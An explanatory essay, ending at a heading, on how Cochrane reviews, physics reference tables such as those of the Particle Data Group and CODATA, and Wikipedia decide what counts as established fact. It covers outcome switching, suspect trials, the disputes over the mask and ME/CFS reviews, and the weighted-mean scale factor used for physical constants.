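If only the top grade forecasts well, the number of findings that receive it matters. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues drew a random sample of 35% of the Cochrane reviews published between January 2008 and March 2021. The sample contained 1,567 treatments that had GRADE ratings and had been compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care.

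Review authors rated the evidence on the first-listed main outcome "high" for 158 of these treatments, about one in ten. For 106 of those, the evidence also showed a statistically significant benefit, and review authors judged 87 of the 106 effective (5.6% of the sample).

The other 94% may still work, and most of them just have weaker evidence. The best available rating was "moderate" for 30% of the sample, and many doctors would happily act on evidence of that quality. Reviews published since 2008 may also be unrepresentative, because a treatment as dramatically effective as penicillin doesn't need a new placebo comparison. Still, the figures show that little of medicine is settled by Cochrane's own standard. An AI developer who wanted only the findings most likely to last would get a fairly small set of facts.

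That set would contain even less about safety. Howick and colleagues found figures on harms for only 37% of the treatments. A treatment can have a "high" grade for its benefit and no grade for its side effects.

### Outcomes that change after the protocol

A grade applies to the outcomes in a review, but not to how the authors chose them. Suppose a treatment does nothing and the authors examine five unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If the authors then move that outcome to the top of the review, they present a chance result as a main finding, even if every trial behind it was flawless.

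Protocols exist to prevent this, but authors often depart from them. Shah, Egan and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome reporting bias in Cochrane systematic reviews*, compared 350 Cochrane reviews from 2007 to 2014 with their protocols and found that the outcomes differed in 150 of them, or 43%. Half of those 150 reviews had a new outcome, 64 had a redefined one and 45 lacked a planned one. In 23, the authors had promoted a secondary outcome to primary. This is surprising because 86% of Cochrane's editorial groups said in a survey that they always check that the final review analyses the planned outcomes.

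Many changes are made for legitimate reasons, such as discovering that the planned outcome was badly defined. Shah and colleagues therefore looked for explanations in the reviews, and wrote to the authors when they found none. In 61 of the 150 reviews, the changes seemed unrelated to the results. In 35, the authors had made the change after seeing the results, and in the other 54 Shah and colleagues found no explanation. Suspicious changes therefore affected at least 10% of all 350 reviews, and would have affected 25% if every unexplained change were suspicious.

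Shah and colleagues did not check whether any of these changes altered a conclusion, so the figures measure the opportunity for bias rather than its effect. They cite a more worrying earlier study by Kirkham and colleagues, which found that authors were 66% more likely to promote an outcome when the result was significant.

Trial researchers do the same thing, and this can mislead even a reviewer who has followed the protocol perfectly. If five trials measured pain but only the three with good results reported it, the pooled average will be too favourable. *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*, a tutorial for review authors, summarises the ORBIT project, which estimated the effect of such omissions across a large group of Cochrane reviews. More than a third included at least one trial that had probably left out an outcome because the result was unfavourable. After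 adjusting for the missing results, the ORBIT researchers found that nearly a fifth of the significant findings on main outcomes would no longer have been significant.

GRADE lets reviewers lower a grade for missing results, but they often notice the problem and then leave it out of their interpretation. *Rethinking the assessment of risk of bias due to selective reporting* covers 586 Cochrane reviews. In 31% of them, the reviewers had rated at least one trial at high risk of bias because it had not fully reported an outcome. In a random sample of those reviews, only 30% of the reviewers mentioned the missing data when they interpreted the results.

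### Trials that may not be genuine

Risk-of-bias checks assume that a trial took place more or less as its authors describe. This assumption failed during the COVID-19 pandemic in reviews of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. Cochrane's *New tool helps researchers spot problematic trials before they distort evidence* reports that reviewers had pooled some trials that were not authentic, according to health authorities in the US, the UK and the EU. Later high-quality trials suggested that the drug had little or no benefit.

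A fabricated trial can raise the grade given to the evidence as well as distort the average. In the previous section's invented example, Ruth graded the evidence for a nausea drug "low", partly because the benefit depended on the unblinded trial C. Suppose there is also a fabricated trial D, in which 20 of 200 patients felt sick with the drug and 40 of 200 without it. Its author describes perfect randomisation and blinding, which is easy to write.

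When Ruth leaves out trial C this time, the risk ratio is 0.65, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.88. The benefit no longer depends on the unblinded trial, so she has no reason to lower the grade a level for bias. The four results still differ no more than chance would produce, so she finds no inconsistency. The 400 fabricated patients have raised her grade to "moderate" and changed the published sentence from "may reduce" to "probably reduces".

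Since 2021, Cochrane has told its authors to leave out trials whose data raise serious doubts, but it did not at first recommend a method for finding them. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) tried 72 possible checks on 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. For instance, assessors asked whether a trial could have recruited so many patients in the time stated, and whether its reported averages were mathematically possible. They had some concerns about the authenticity of 25% of the trials and serious concerns about another 6%. Removing all of these trials would leave 22% of the analyses with none.

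The trials that worried the assessors did not generally have worse risk-of-bias ratings. On one item, whether staff could foresee the next patient's assignment, the assessors were less likely to have concerns about trials that the reviewers had rated as high-risk. This fits the example of trial D, since a fabricator can describe an ideal procedure even where an honest researcher would admit to a flawed one.

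Wilkinson and colleagues also found no link with the GRADE ratings, but a link would have been hard to detect because the ratings varied so little. Forty of the 50 reviews were graded "low" or "very low" and only three "high". The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial link in one direction or a modest one in the other.

The 25% and 6% also should not be read as rates of fraud. Wilkinson and colleagues say that assessors found many of the checks hard to understand or apply, which may have made the assessors too suspicious. One statistical check tends to raise false alarms when measurements are skewed, and 28% of the trials failed or possibly failed it. Another could flag honest results because journals round their numbers. The assessors did not have to be specialists in research fraud, and for nearly half of the reviews they had little or no familiarity with the medical topic.

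The sample was also unusual, because Wilkinson and colleagues did not select the reviews at random. To keep the work manageable, they chose analyses with no more than about five trials, and 54% of the analyses contained only one. Analyses this small can end up empty much more easily.

Other evidence suggests that the problem is real, though its exact size is uncertain. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 26% of the randomised trials submitted to one anaesthesia journal were problematic. It also cites a study of 847 systematic reviews that included trials later retracted. Removing those trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the meta-analyses and reversed its direction in just over 8%. Journals can take years to retract a problematic trial, and often never do, so reviewers cannot wait for a retraction notice.

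This work produced a tool called INSPECT-SR, which the BMJ published on 24 September 2026. Cochrane has endorsed it for use in its reviews. Its developers cut the long list of checks to 21 through two survey rounds, each with more than 130 experts, and then a series of meetings. Three checks cover retractions and other notices, five cover how the researchers ran the trial, two cover the text and figures, and 11 cover the results.

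Two reviewers should apply the checks independently, before they assess risk of bias, and then agree on whether they have no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. There is no scoring formula, and a single failed check does not automatically disqualify a trial. Reviewers should exclude trials that raise serious concerns. For trials that raise only some concerns, they should run the analysis with and without the trial to see whether the result changes. The tool's developers stress that it cannot distinguish fraud from an honest but fatal error, so a bad result is not an accusation of fraud.

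The checks took testers a median of 45 minutes per trial. For a review of ten trials with two reviewers, that is about 15 hours of extra work, which is modest compared with the rest of the process. Of the 40 people who gave feedback on the draft, 37 thought their judgments were reasonable. But the exercise did not measure how many fabricated trials the tool catches, or how many genuine ones it wrongly excludes. Measuring that would require a set of trials already known, by other means, to be genuine or fabricated.

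## How Cochrane handles a dispute over a published review

A reader who spots a suspect trial in a published review, or thinks the review's conclusion is wrong, can object in several ways. Cochrane's staff and the review's own authors make nearly all the decisions that follow.

| Step | Who decides | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Cochrane's research integrity team | The comment, if the team publishes it |
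| Reply | The review's authors | Their answer, including any change they plan |
| Editorial note | Cochrane's editors | A notice attached to the review |
| Amendment or update | The authors revise, and the editors approve | A new version of the review |
| Withdrawal | Cochrane's editors | A label marking the review as withdrawn |
| Complaint | Cochrane's staff, then an appeals board | Usually nothing, unless one side publishes the letters |

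Before mid-2023, the editors in charge of a review usually did not publish a comment until they had dealt with it. Under the current process, described in Cochrane's *Comments on published articles*, a central team publishes the comment and then forwards it to the review's authors, who are responsible for answering. Readers see criticism sooner, but the authors decide whether criticism of their own review is right.

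Cochrane counts a change to a review as an update only if it includes a new search for studies. Any other change is an amendment. Cochrane tightened its withdrawal policy in July 2019. Before then, it could withdraw a review because the question was out of date or a newer review had replaced it. According to Retraction Watch's *Thousands demand withdrawal of review article recommending exercise therapy for chronic fatigue* (2025), the policy now follows journal rules on retraction, which concern work too seriously flawed for anyone to rely on its findings.

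Complaints are for failures or severe misjudgements by Cochrane itself. Under the procedure in use since March 2024, staff acknowledge a complaint within three working days and, if possible, say within three weeks whether they will investigate. The complainant has 30 days from the response to appeal to a board of Cochrane's leaders, which may include the editor-in-chief. After that, some complainants can go to an outside body, such as the Committee on Publication Ethics. The procedure sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

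Cochrane's conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent some disputes. Under a policy adopted in 2020, the first and last authors and about two-thirds of the team must be free of relevant financial conflicts. Authors make a new declaration for each update, and they can appeal if Cochrane rules against them. Authors who hold strong opinions generally only have to disclose them. Tom Jefferson, an epidemiologist at Oxford, declared that he had expressed opinions in the popular media on physical measures against viruses, and he remained lead author of Cochrane's review of those measures.

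### The mask review

Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues (2023) published the latest version of that review, *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, in January 2023. It covers 78 randomised trials of measures such as masks and hand-washing. These are the pooled results for surgical masks in the community, compared with no masks:

| Outcome | Trials | Participants | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Certainty |
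|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu-like or COVID-like illness | 9 | 276,917 | 0.95 | 0.84 to 1.09 | Moderate |
| Laboratory-confirmed flu or COVID-19 | 6 | 13,919 | 1.01 | 0.72 to 1.42 | Moderate |

Jefferson and colleagues wrote that wearing masks "probably makes little or no difference" to either outcome. They warned that bias in the trials and low adherence made it hard to draw firm conclusions.

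The intervals are wide. If 100 in every 1,000 people without masks caught a confirmed infection, the second result would be compatible with anything from 72 to 142 infections per 1,000 people with masks.

The trials also measured the effect of handing out masks or encouraging people to wear them, while most readers wanted to know the effect of wearing one. Many people given or encouraged to wear masks didn't wear them. In the most heavily weighted community trial, in Bangladesh, 42.3% of the mask group wore masks, compared with 13.3% of the comparison group. If masks halved the risk for everyone who wore one and did nothing for anyone else, the average risk in the mask group would be 1 − 0.423 × 0.5, or 0.79 times the risk without a mask. In the comparison group it would be 1 − 0.133 × 0.5, or 0.93 times. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.84, so the trial would show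 only about a 16% reduction in infections even though masks halved the wearer's risk.

Jefferson's public statements were much less cautious than the review. In an interview quoted in Demasi (2023), he said there was "just no evidence" that masks "make any difference. Full stop." Newspaper columnists and people on social media wrote that Cochrane had shown that masks don't work.

On 10 March 2023, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that interpretation "inaccurate and misleading" in *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023). She described the results as inconclusive and said the review could not establish whether wearing a mask reduces a person's own risk. She also apologised for the wording of the plain-language summary and said Cochrane was discussing changes to the summary and abstract with the authors.

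The sentence she apologised for, which said the authors were "uncertain" whether masks help to slow the spread of viruses, was an odd choice because it was one of the most cautious in the review. The bigger problem was that they had described the same evidence in three ways, which signal different levels of certainty in Cochrane's standard wording. On Cochrane's web page about the review, the summary begins with "uncertain" and later says masks "may make little to no difference" to flu-like illness, while the abstract replaces "may" with "probably" for the same outcome.

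### Who was right about the wording?

Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist who studies masks, told FactCheck.org that the phrase "probably makes little or no difference" was problematic. The confidence intervals include reductions of 16% and 28%, which he would not call little or no difference. In the same article, *What the Cochrane Review Says About Masks For COVID-19*, the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz argues that the certainty should have been rated "very low" because the review pooled flu trials with COVID-19 trials. Only two of the 12 main mask trials concerned COVID-19. Julii Brainard, who has published her own review of masks, thought the pooling was reasonable but agreed that the main message should be uncertainty.

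The authors could reply that their wording was normal for Cochrane. Vinay Prasad's research team at the University of California, San Francisco, whose work Piper (2024) describes, compared it with the wording of 20 recent Cochrane reviews in which a main result was compatible with no effect and had moderate or high certainty. In 19, the authors wrote that the treatment made no difference, or used similar words. In the other, they called the effect "unclear".

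This is good evidence that Cochrane singled out the mask review, but weaker evidence that the wording was right. Some other reviews had much narrower intervals, so the phrase suited them better. Where the intervals were just as wide, the authors may have made the same mistake and escaped attention because their subject was less controversial.

### Disagreements about the data

*What a New Review Reveals About the Mask Effectiveness Debate*, a post on Hilda Bastian's blog, Absolutely Maybe, compares the calculations behind the mask result with a later review by Trish Greenhalgh and colleagues. Bastian is a founding member of Cochrane and co-author of the study of "stable" reviews described earlier. For flu-like and COVID-like illness, Greenhalgh's team found a risk ratio of 0.89 (interval 0.87 to 0.91), a modest but clear benefit.

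Bastian suspects the difference comes mainly from one flu trial. Jefferson and colleagues included it in their review but left it out of the pooled average because they did not consider it a "proper" randomised trial. Cochrane's guidance suggests calculating the average both with and without a doubtful trial, and Bastian says Jefferson's team did not report doing so.

The missing flu trial probably mattered less than the two teams' disagreement over how precise the Bangladesh trial was. In Greenhalgh's analysis, the Bangladesh trial alone has a risk ratio of 0.89 and an interval from 0.87 to 0.91. The pooled figures are the same, so that trial must supply nearly all the weight. Jefferson and colleagues gave the same trial an interval from 0.81 to 0.94. By the inverse-variance formula, that difference in precision alone reduces the trial's weight to about one-eleventh of what it was in Greenhalgh's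 analysis.

Other critics objected to relying on trials at all. Scientific American's *What Went Wrong with a Highly Publicized COVID Mask Analysis?* cites Kansas, where COVID-19 rates fell in 24 counties with mask mandates and rose in 81 that had opted out. Counties that keep a mandate may also have more cautious residents, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of masks. Still, Jefferson and colleagues chose to exclude such evidence. Earlier versions of their review had included non-randomised studies, which they dropped in 2020 because they judged that there were now enough trials.

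### Who spoke for Cochrane?

Jefferson had given his interpretation in an interview, which Cochrane's editors could not amend as they can a review, so Soares-Weiser corrected it in a public statement, outside the usual routes. *Still Open Season on Scientists* (2023), published in Trust the Evidence, a newsletter that Jefferson co-writes, complains that she consulted none of the review's authors first and that Cochrane had not contacted them 13 days later.

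*After Throwing Scientists Under the Bus for a Media Smearing, Cochrane Backtracks*, a Disinformation Chronicle article openly hostile to Soares-Weiser, quotes an email from Michael Brown, the editor who had signed off the review. Brown told an author that he had "stood by the conclusions" when a *New York Times* writer interviewed him. Soares-Weiser's statement also confused some people about the review's status. Rochelle Walensky, then head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, wrongly told Congress that Cochrane had retracted it.

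Soares-Weiser had the stronger argument about what the evidence showed, but the authors had a fair complaint about how she acted. Cochrane had approved their wording, and she could have asked for their response before apologising for it.

In June 2024, Cochrane announced that it was no longer seeking changes. After discussions with the authors, it had decided that revising the summary and abstract "would not impact the scientific integrity of the content". According to Piper, the editors added that the authors had already answered the main criticisms in the review's comments section. The original sentence and the apology for it are both still on Cochrane's website.

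### Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome

In *Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome*, Larun and colleagues concluded that exercise therapy probably reduces fatigue in adults with the illness, which is also known as ME/CFS. Exertion can make its symptoms much worse, and many patients say exercise therapy made them more ill.

After a complaint in 2018, David Tovey, then Cochrane's editor-in-chief, decided to withdraw the chronic fatigue review temporarily so that its authors could respond. In a Reuters interview, which a Welsh patient charity reposted as *Science journal to withdraw chronic fatigue review amid patient activist complaints*, he said the decision was not a response to patient pressure. The authors spent months revising the review, and Cochrane published an amended version in October 2019.

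Soares-Weiser, who had succeeded Tovey, acknowledged that the review still used a question and methods from 2002, and that its trials used definitions of the illness from the 1990s. Cochrane promised a full update, with advice from an independent group that would include patient organisations, and chose Bastian to lead the group. Bastian (2021) publicly declared that she had written two blog posts expressing strong opinions about the review. The posts gave supporters of exercise therapy some reason to question her independence.

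Cochrane cancelled the update in December 2024. Its *Update on 'Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome'* says that there was too little new research and that Cochrane lacked the resources to oversee the work. According to *2023 Open Letter, complaints, petition updates regarding Cochrane* (2024), the patient forum Science for ME's record of its campaign, the new authors had submitted a draft protocol almost two years before the cancellation, but Cochrane never showed it to the advisory group.

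The shortage of resources is believable, because Cochrane had lost much of its UK funding. The lack of new trials is a less persuasive reason. Cochrane had promised the update largely because the review's question and methods were old, and they were old whether or not anyone had run new trials.

Campaigners also point to new evidence, especially MAGENTA, a trial in young people published in 2024. They report that 27% of those assigned to graded exercise got significantly worse. But both groups in the trial followed an activity programme, so the figure does not show how many would have got worse without one.

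A Cochrane spokesperson told Retraction Watch that none of the requests to withdraw the review met the criteria for retraction. Bastian thinks the review has "really severe problems" but agrees that it does not meet the new threshold. Jo Edwards, an emeritus professor of medicine at University College London, disagrees and calls the review misleading. Campaigners argue that Cochrane's policy also allows withdrawal when following a review's conclusions could harm patients. They note that NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, stopped recommending exercise as a therapy for ME/CFS in 2021.

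An editorial note could have warned readers without withdrawing the review. In 2024, the advisory group asked Cochrane to say that the review was out of date and that doctors should not base treatment decisions on it, but Cochrane refused. That December, it added a note about the cancelled update and gave the otherwise unchanged review a 2024 publication date, even though the search for studies had ended in May 2014. Science for ME quotes a Cochrane policy that adding a note should not create a new citation.

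Criticisms of the 2019 text were then labelled as concerning "a previous version". Candish (2025), in *Some small changes for the better*, quotes a revised note from March 2025 that gives the 2014 search date but still has no warning about clinical use.

The comment and complaint routes worked no better. In 2020, an editor answered a detailed comment by promising that the update's authors would consider it, but there was no update. Science for ME complained in October 2023 and said it still had no ruling in January 2025. Without a ruling, it could not use the appeals board. This is one party's account, but the written procedure makes such a delay possible.

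The review was still on Cochrane's website in September 2026, more than 12 years after its authors last searched for studies. Science for ME's petition for its withdrawal had 16,447 signatures in July. The signatures show how strongly people feel about the review, but neither they nor its continued publication is a test of its conclusions.

### The HPV vaccine review and Peter Gøtzsche

In May 2018, Cochrane published a review of 26 trials of vaccines against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers. It reported that the vaccines protect young women against precancerous changes in the cervix. In July, Lars Jørgensen, Peter Gøtzsche and Tom Jefferson, the mask review's lead author, argued in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* that the reviewers had missed nearly half of the eligible trials and overlooked evidence of bias.

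Cochrane's editors investigated and replied in September that the critics had substantially overstated their case. The reviewers had missed a few trials, but adding them made little or no difference to the main results. Outside researchers could check this by comparing the two sides' lists of trials.

Gøtzsche was a founding member of Cochrane and the director of its Nordic centre. Later that month, Cochrane's governing board voted six to five, with one abstention, to expel him. Four board members resigned in protest, including Gerald Gartlehner, who had led the 2015 test of GRADE's grades. The board said it expelled Gøtzsche for a long pattern of behaviour, including using Cochrane's letterhead for personal views, and not for his criticism of the vaccine review. Gøtzsche said Cochrane was punishing him for dissent and had grown too close to industry.

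The complaint about the letterhead came before the HPV article, and that timing supports the board's account. But the vote took place within two weeks of the editors' reply, so suspicion was understandable. Counting trials could settle much of the argument about the vaccines, but not the question of how far a director could criticise Cochrane in public while still representing it.

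## How physics reference tables set the accepted value of a quantity

Much of the argument over Cochrane's mask review was about how to put a wide interval into words. The physics tables mostly avoid that problem by giving a number and an error, such as 10.17 ± 0.12. Later measurements show whether the error was large enough.

### Choosing the measurements

The Particle Data Group lists the relevant measurements it finds in journals and marks which ones it used for the published value. It may leave a measurement out of that value if the measurement has low statistical significance, rests on assumptions the group questions, or clearly conflicts with results that seem more reliable. The group usually says how it decided what was "more reliable", and admits that the criterion is sometimes "quite subjective".

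The group cites work by Barry Taylor of the US National Bureau of Standards, who compared several ways of averaging inconsistent data and concluded that the choice of method made less difference than which data were included. It is hard to design a formula that handles a result far from the rest, because sometimes that result is wrong and sometimes the others are.

The physicists who compiled the 1963 table of recommended values threw out the wrong data when they chose a value for the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. They gave its inverse as 137.0388 ± 0.0006. By 1969 the recommended value had fallen to 137.0360 ± 0.0002, a change of more than four times the combined error.

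### The weighted mean and the scale factor

After choosing the measurements, the Particle Data Group usually combines them with the same inverse-variance average that Cochrane's reviewers use. Suppose three laboratories report 10.0, 10.4 and 10.1, each with an error of ±0.1. The errors are equal, so the weighted mean is the ordinary average, 10.17, and its error is 0.1/√3, or about 0.06.

That 0.06 depends only on the errors the laboratories stated. It would be the same if they had reported 5, 10 and 15.5. The group therefore checks how far the results lie from the mean, measured in units of their own errors:

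χ² = Σ((xᵢ − x̄) / δxᵢ)² = (−1.67)² + (2.33)² + (−0.67)² = 8.67

Here xᵢ is each result, δxᵢ is its error and x̄ is the mean. If the stated errors were right, χ² would be about N − 1 on average, where N is the number of measurements. With three measurements that is 2, and chance would produce a value as high as 8.67 only about 1.3% of the time. The group then calculates a scale factor:

S = √(χ² / (N − 1)) = √(8.67 / 2) = 2.08

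The group multiplies the error by S, so the published value becomes 10.17 ± 0.12. It does this because at least one laboratory has probably underestimated its error. Since nobody knows which, the group assumes that they all did so by the same factor. It prints S with the result as a warning, and anyone who disagrees with the adjustment can divide the error by S to undo it.

The group never uses S to shrink an error. If χ²/(N − 1) is 1 or less and there are no known problems with the data, it leaves the error unchanged. If the ratio is "very large", the group may give no average, or give one with an educated guess at the error. It sets no number for "very large", so someone would have to judge whether the ratio of 4.3 in the example above qualifies.

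Scaling widens the error but does not move the mean. If the second laboratory was right and the true value is 10.4, the mean is off by four times the original error and still by almost twice the scaled one. Scaling also applies only when the laboratories disagree. If all three used the same faulty calibration and reported 10.1, 10.1 and 10.2, χ² would be small and the group would publish the original, narrow error.

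### How CODATA fits the constants together

CODATA's task group has a harder job because the fundamental constants depend on one another. If one experiment measures the ratio of two constants and another measures one of them directly, the two results together give a value for the other constant. A direct measurement of that constant then tests all three results. The task group puts the equations linking the measurements to the constants into one calculation and finds the set of values that fits the measurements best, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Physicists call this a least-squares adjustment. According to Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, the American physicist Raymond Birge made the first one in 1929.

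The task group also discards data and widens errors. The Birge ratio, which physicists calculate much as they calculate S, is one guide to how much to widen the errors in a set of results.

The calculation of accepted values relies on theory as well as experiment. David Newell, writing as chair of the task group, said that its 2014 adjustment assumes the underlying physics is valid, including special relativity and quantum mechanics. Even if the theory is right, physicists can make mistakes in working out what it predicts. Between the 2006 and 2010 tables, the fine-structure constant moved by 6.5 standard errors because of a mistake in a long theoretical calculation about the electron's magnetism.

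The task group's stated purpose is to provide a "self-consistent set" of values, as quoted in Physics Today's *Adjusting the values of the fundamental constants*. Self-consistency is useful because two engineers who start from the same table should not get conflicting answers, but it does not guarantee that the values are correct.

### How past errors held up

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, reprinted from 1986) is the best-known test of whether stated errors are large enough. Henrion and Fischhoff compared old estimates with later accepted values. If the stated errors were accurate, the later value should fall outside an estimate's 98% interval 2% of the time. This happened for 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

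Chance can't explain a median of 14%, let alone 57%, even though some of those sets are small and a single miss in 14 makes 7%. The recommended values had the same problem, and often fell outside the range that an earlier table had given.

In the one exception that Henrion and Fischhoff found, the experimenters knew what answer they should get. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, explains that they were comparing two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, and the ratio should have been exactly one if every calibration was correct. Given their stated errors, the results had only a 1 in 200 chance of clustering so close to one. The experimenters may have kept looking for faults until they got the expected ratio.

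Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, used a much larger sample of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity by dividing the difference between them by their combined error:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two stated errors. For the laboratories that reported 10.0 and 10.4, z is 0.4/0.141, or 2.8. If errors follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, z should exceed 2 in fewer than 5% of pairs and should almost never exceed 5. This is what Bailey found:

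| Measurements | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Medical trials from Cochrane reviews | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

Typical errors were not far off. In particle physics, 41% of pairs differed by more than one combined error, compared with an expected 32%. But large disagreements were far too common. A range covering 95% of the differences would have to extend 3.7 combined errors on either side in particle physics and 7.2 for the fundamental constants, instead of the textbook 1.96.

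This counts against the Particle Data Group's assumption, which underlies the scale factor, that every laboratory is slightly overconfident. Bailey's data look more as if most laboratories are about right and a few are badly wrong. He recommends statistical methods that are less sensitive to outliers, such as the median. In the three-laboratory example, the median is 10.1, and it would still be 10.1 if the second laboratory had reported 12. The median would not help if the other two laboratories were wrong.

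The similar figures for physics and medicine are surprising. Two drug trials can disagree because their patients differ, but a particle has the same mass wherever it is measured, so physicists have less excuse for disagreeing. However, their errors are usually much smaller relative to the quantity they are measuring, so a disagreement of five times the error may be tiny in absolute terms.

Bailey tested individual measurements, including some that the tables had dropped, so his percentages are not failure rates for the published averages. The Particle Data Group offers more favourable evidence in its *History plots* (2024), which show how its values for a few particle properties have changed between editions. The group describes most of these graphs as "a dull progression toward greater precision", but it accepts that values sometimes move further than the quoted errors. The group chose these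 few graphs itself, so they are weaker evidence than a full count would be.

### The argument over the strength of gravity

Laboratories have never agreed closely on Newton's gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of gravity. It accounts for 89 of the 320 measurements of fundamental constants in Bailey's sample, and extreme disagreements were less common when he left G out.

In 1996, a team at PTB, Germany's national measurement institute, reported a value for the gravitational constant, G, that was 50 standard errors from the accepted one. It took eight years to trace the discrepancy to a plausible but wrong assumption about part of the apparatus. In the meantime, CODATA had to publish its 1998 table, which kept almost the same value for G but gave a stated uncertainty about 12 times larger than in 1986.

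Newer measurements of the gravitational constant, G, are more precise, but they still disagree. For its 2018 table, the task group combined 16 of them after multiplying all their uncertainties by 3.9. The result was 6.67430(15) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², which *On the meaning of uncertainty of measurement* (Grégis, 2022) uses as an example. The digits in brackets are the uncertainty in the last two places, so G is uncertain by about 22 parts in a million. The Rydberg constant, which physicists use to calculate the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, is known more than ten million times more precisely.

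Some statisticians object that widening every error by the same factor penalises measurements that were probably fine. Their proposed method adds more uncertainty to some measurements than to others, and it gave 6.67408 ± 0.00024. The two values are compatible, though the second has a noticeably larger uncertainty.

CODATA left G unchanged in its 2022 set, which is still current, and nobody has explained why the laboratories disagree. A student who looks up G finds one number with its uncertainty in brackets. The Particle Data Group would print a scale factor beside such a value as a warning, but CODATA's table does not, so the student would have to read the task group's full report to learn about the factor of 3.9.

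### Why the errors are still too small

Physicists can measure their overconfidence by counting how often later values fell outside the error ranges in old tables, because those ranges are numerical and the old editions still exist. Cochrane grades certainty in words, so before Gartlehner and colleagues could test the grades, they had to survey experts on how often a "high" certainty finding should last.

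Experimenters cannot predict their next mistake by counting past misses. Random errors shrink as a laboratory takes more readings, but systematic errors, which push every reading the same way, do not. In 1961, Youden warned in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that laboratories differed by large multiples of their estimated errors. Experimenters estimate systematic errors by listing what could go wrong, and they sometimes miss things. At the LEP collider near Geneva, nobody at first considered that stray currents from nearby electric trains were passing through the machine and disturbing measurements of the Z boson's mass. At NIST, a ring that held samples in place slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive decay.

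The tables may bias new measurements by giving experimenters a number to aim for. In its 1980 edition, which Jeng quotes, the Particle Data Group warned of "a psychological danger in preparing tables of 'right' answers". An experimenter whose result disagrees with the table may keep looking for faults until it agrees, and then publish. Bailey found that physics measurements were more likely to agree when they appeared close together in time, which suggests that experimenters shared expectations or methods.

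Henrion and Fischhoff describe the case of a number that measures a slight difference between the behavior of matter and antimatter. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but more accurate ones since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard errors. The scale factor could have given little warning, because it responds only to disagreement among the measurements being averaged.

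Physicists may still underestimate their errors even if they believe they now understand these old mistakes. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024), a study of how astronomers have measured the expansion of the universe, argues that the leading astronomers of the 1970s were also confident in their work and turned out to have underestimated their errors. It also argues that recent measurements by Freedman's team show that Riess's team did the same, but a disagreement between two teams does not by itself show which one is wrong.

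In Bailey's data, leaving out results from before 2000 did not make extreme disagreements rarer in most fields, but it did for stable particles, which are easier to study. More than a third of the newer stable-particle measurements came from two very similar experiments, but the others looked about as good, so the improvement may be real. The most consistent results came from a few national laboratories that share methods and regularly compare their measurements of standards such as length and mass. Even at that level of consistency, Bailey expects about one result in a thousand to be more than five standard errors out, which is over a thousand times the rate expected under a normal distribution.

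## How Wikipedia decides what may be stated as fact

Wikipedia's editors have less freedom than physicists compiling reference tables, who can drop a measurement because they doubt the assumptions behind it. Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, many editors use pseudonyms, and they can't add what they know personally until a reliable publisher has printed it. Each language edition makes its own rules. The English edition, the largest, has three main content policies, which cover what claims editors may include and how they should word them.

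### The three content policies

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, an editor who is certain that something is true must still find a reliable source that has already published it. The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, quoted recent wording of the policy in a draft article from around the start of 2026. A citation must appear right beside any direct quotation, any material that an editor has challenged or is likely to challenge, and any contentious claim about someone who is alive or died recently. The policy puts the burden of proof on whoever adds or restores a claim, so an editor who removes an unsourced sentence does not have to show that it is false.

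The policy against original research bars editors from publishing their own discoveries or combining two sources to reach a conclusion that neither contains. Suppose one newspaper reports that a city cut its budget for bridge inspections, and another reports that a bridge there collapsed a year later. An editor can include both facts but cannot write that the cut caused the collapse.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires editors to describe every significant view in proportion to its support in reliable sources, a principle called due weight. If an official inquiry and six engineering papers blame corroded cables for a bridge collapse, and one professor blames overloaded lorries, editors might give the professor's view one sentence. They would leave out a theory that appears only on a conspiracy website, however many people believed it.

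Editors also have to decide whether to state a claim in Wikipedia's own voice or attribute it to a source. "Corroded cables caused the collapse" presents the claim as settled, while "The official inquiry concluded that corroded cables caused the collapse" attributes it to the inquiry. Under the neutrality policy, editors should not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts. They also should not attribute plain facts, because "according to NASA, the Earth is round" wrongly suggests that the claim is in doubt. The policy does not define how many dissenters make a claim seriously contested, so editors have to argue about whether one dissenting professor is enough.

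### How editors rate sources

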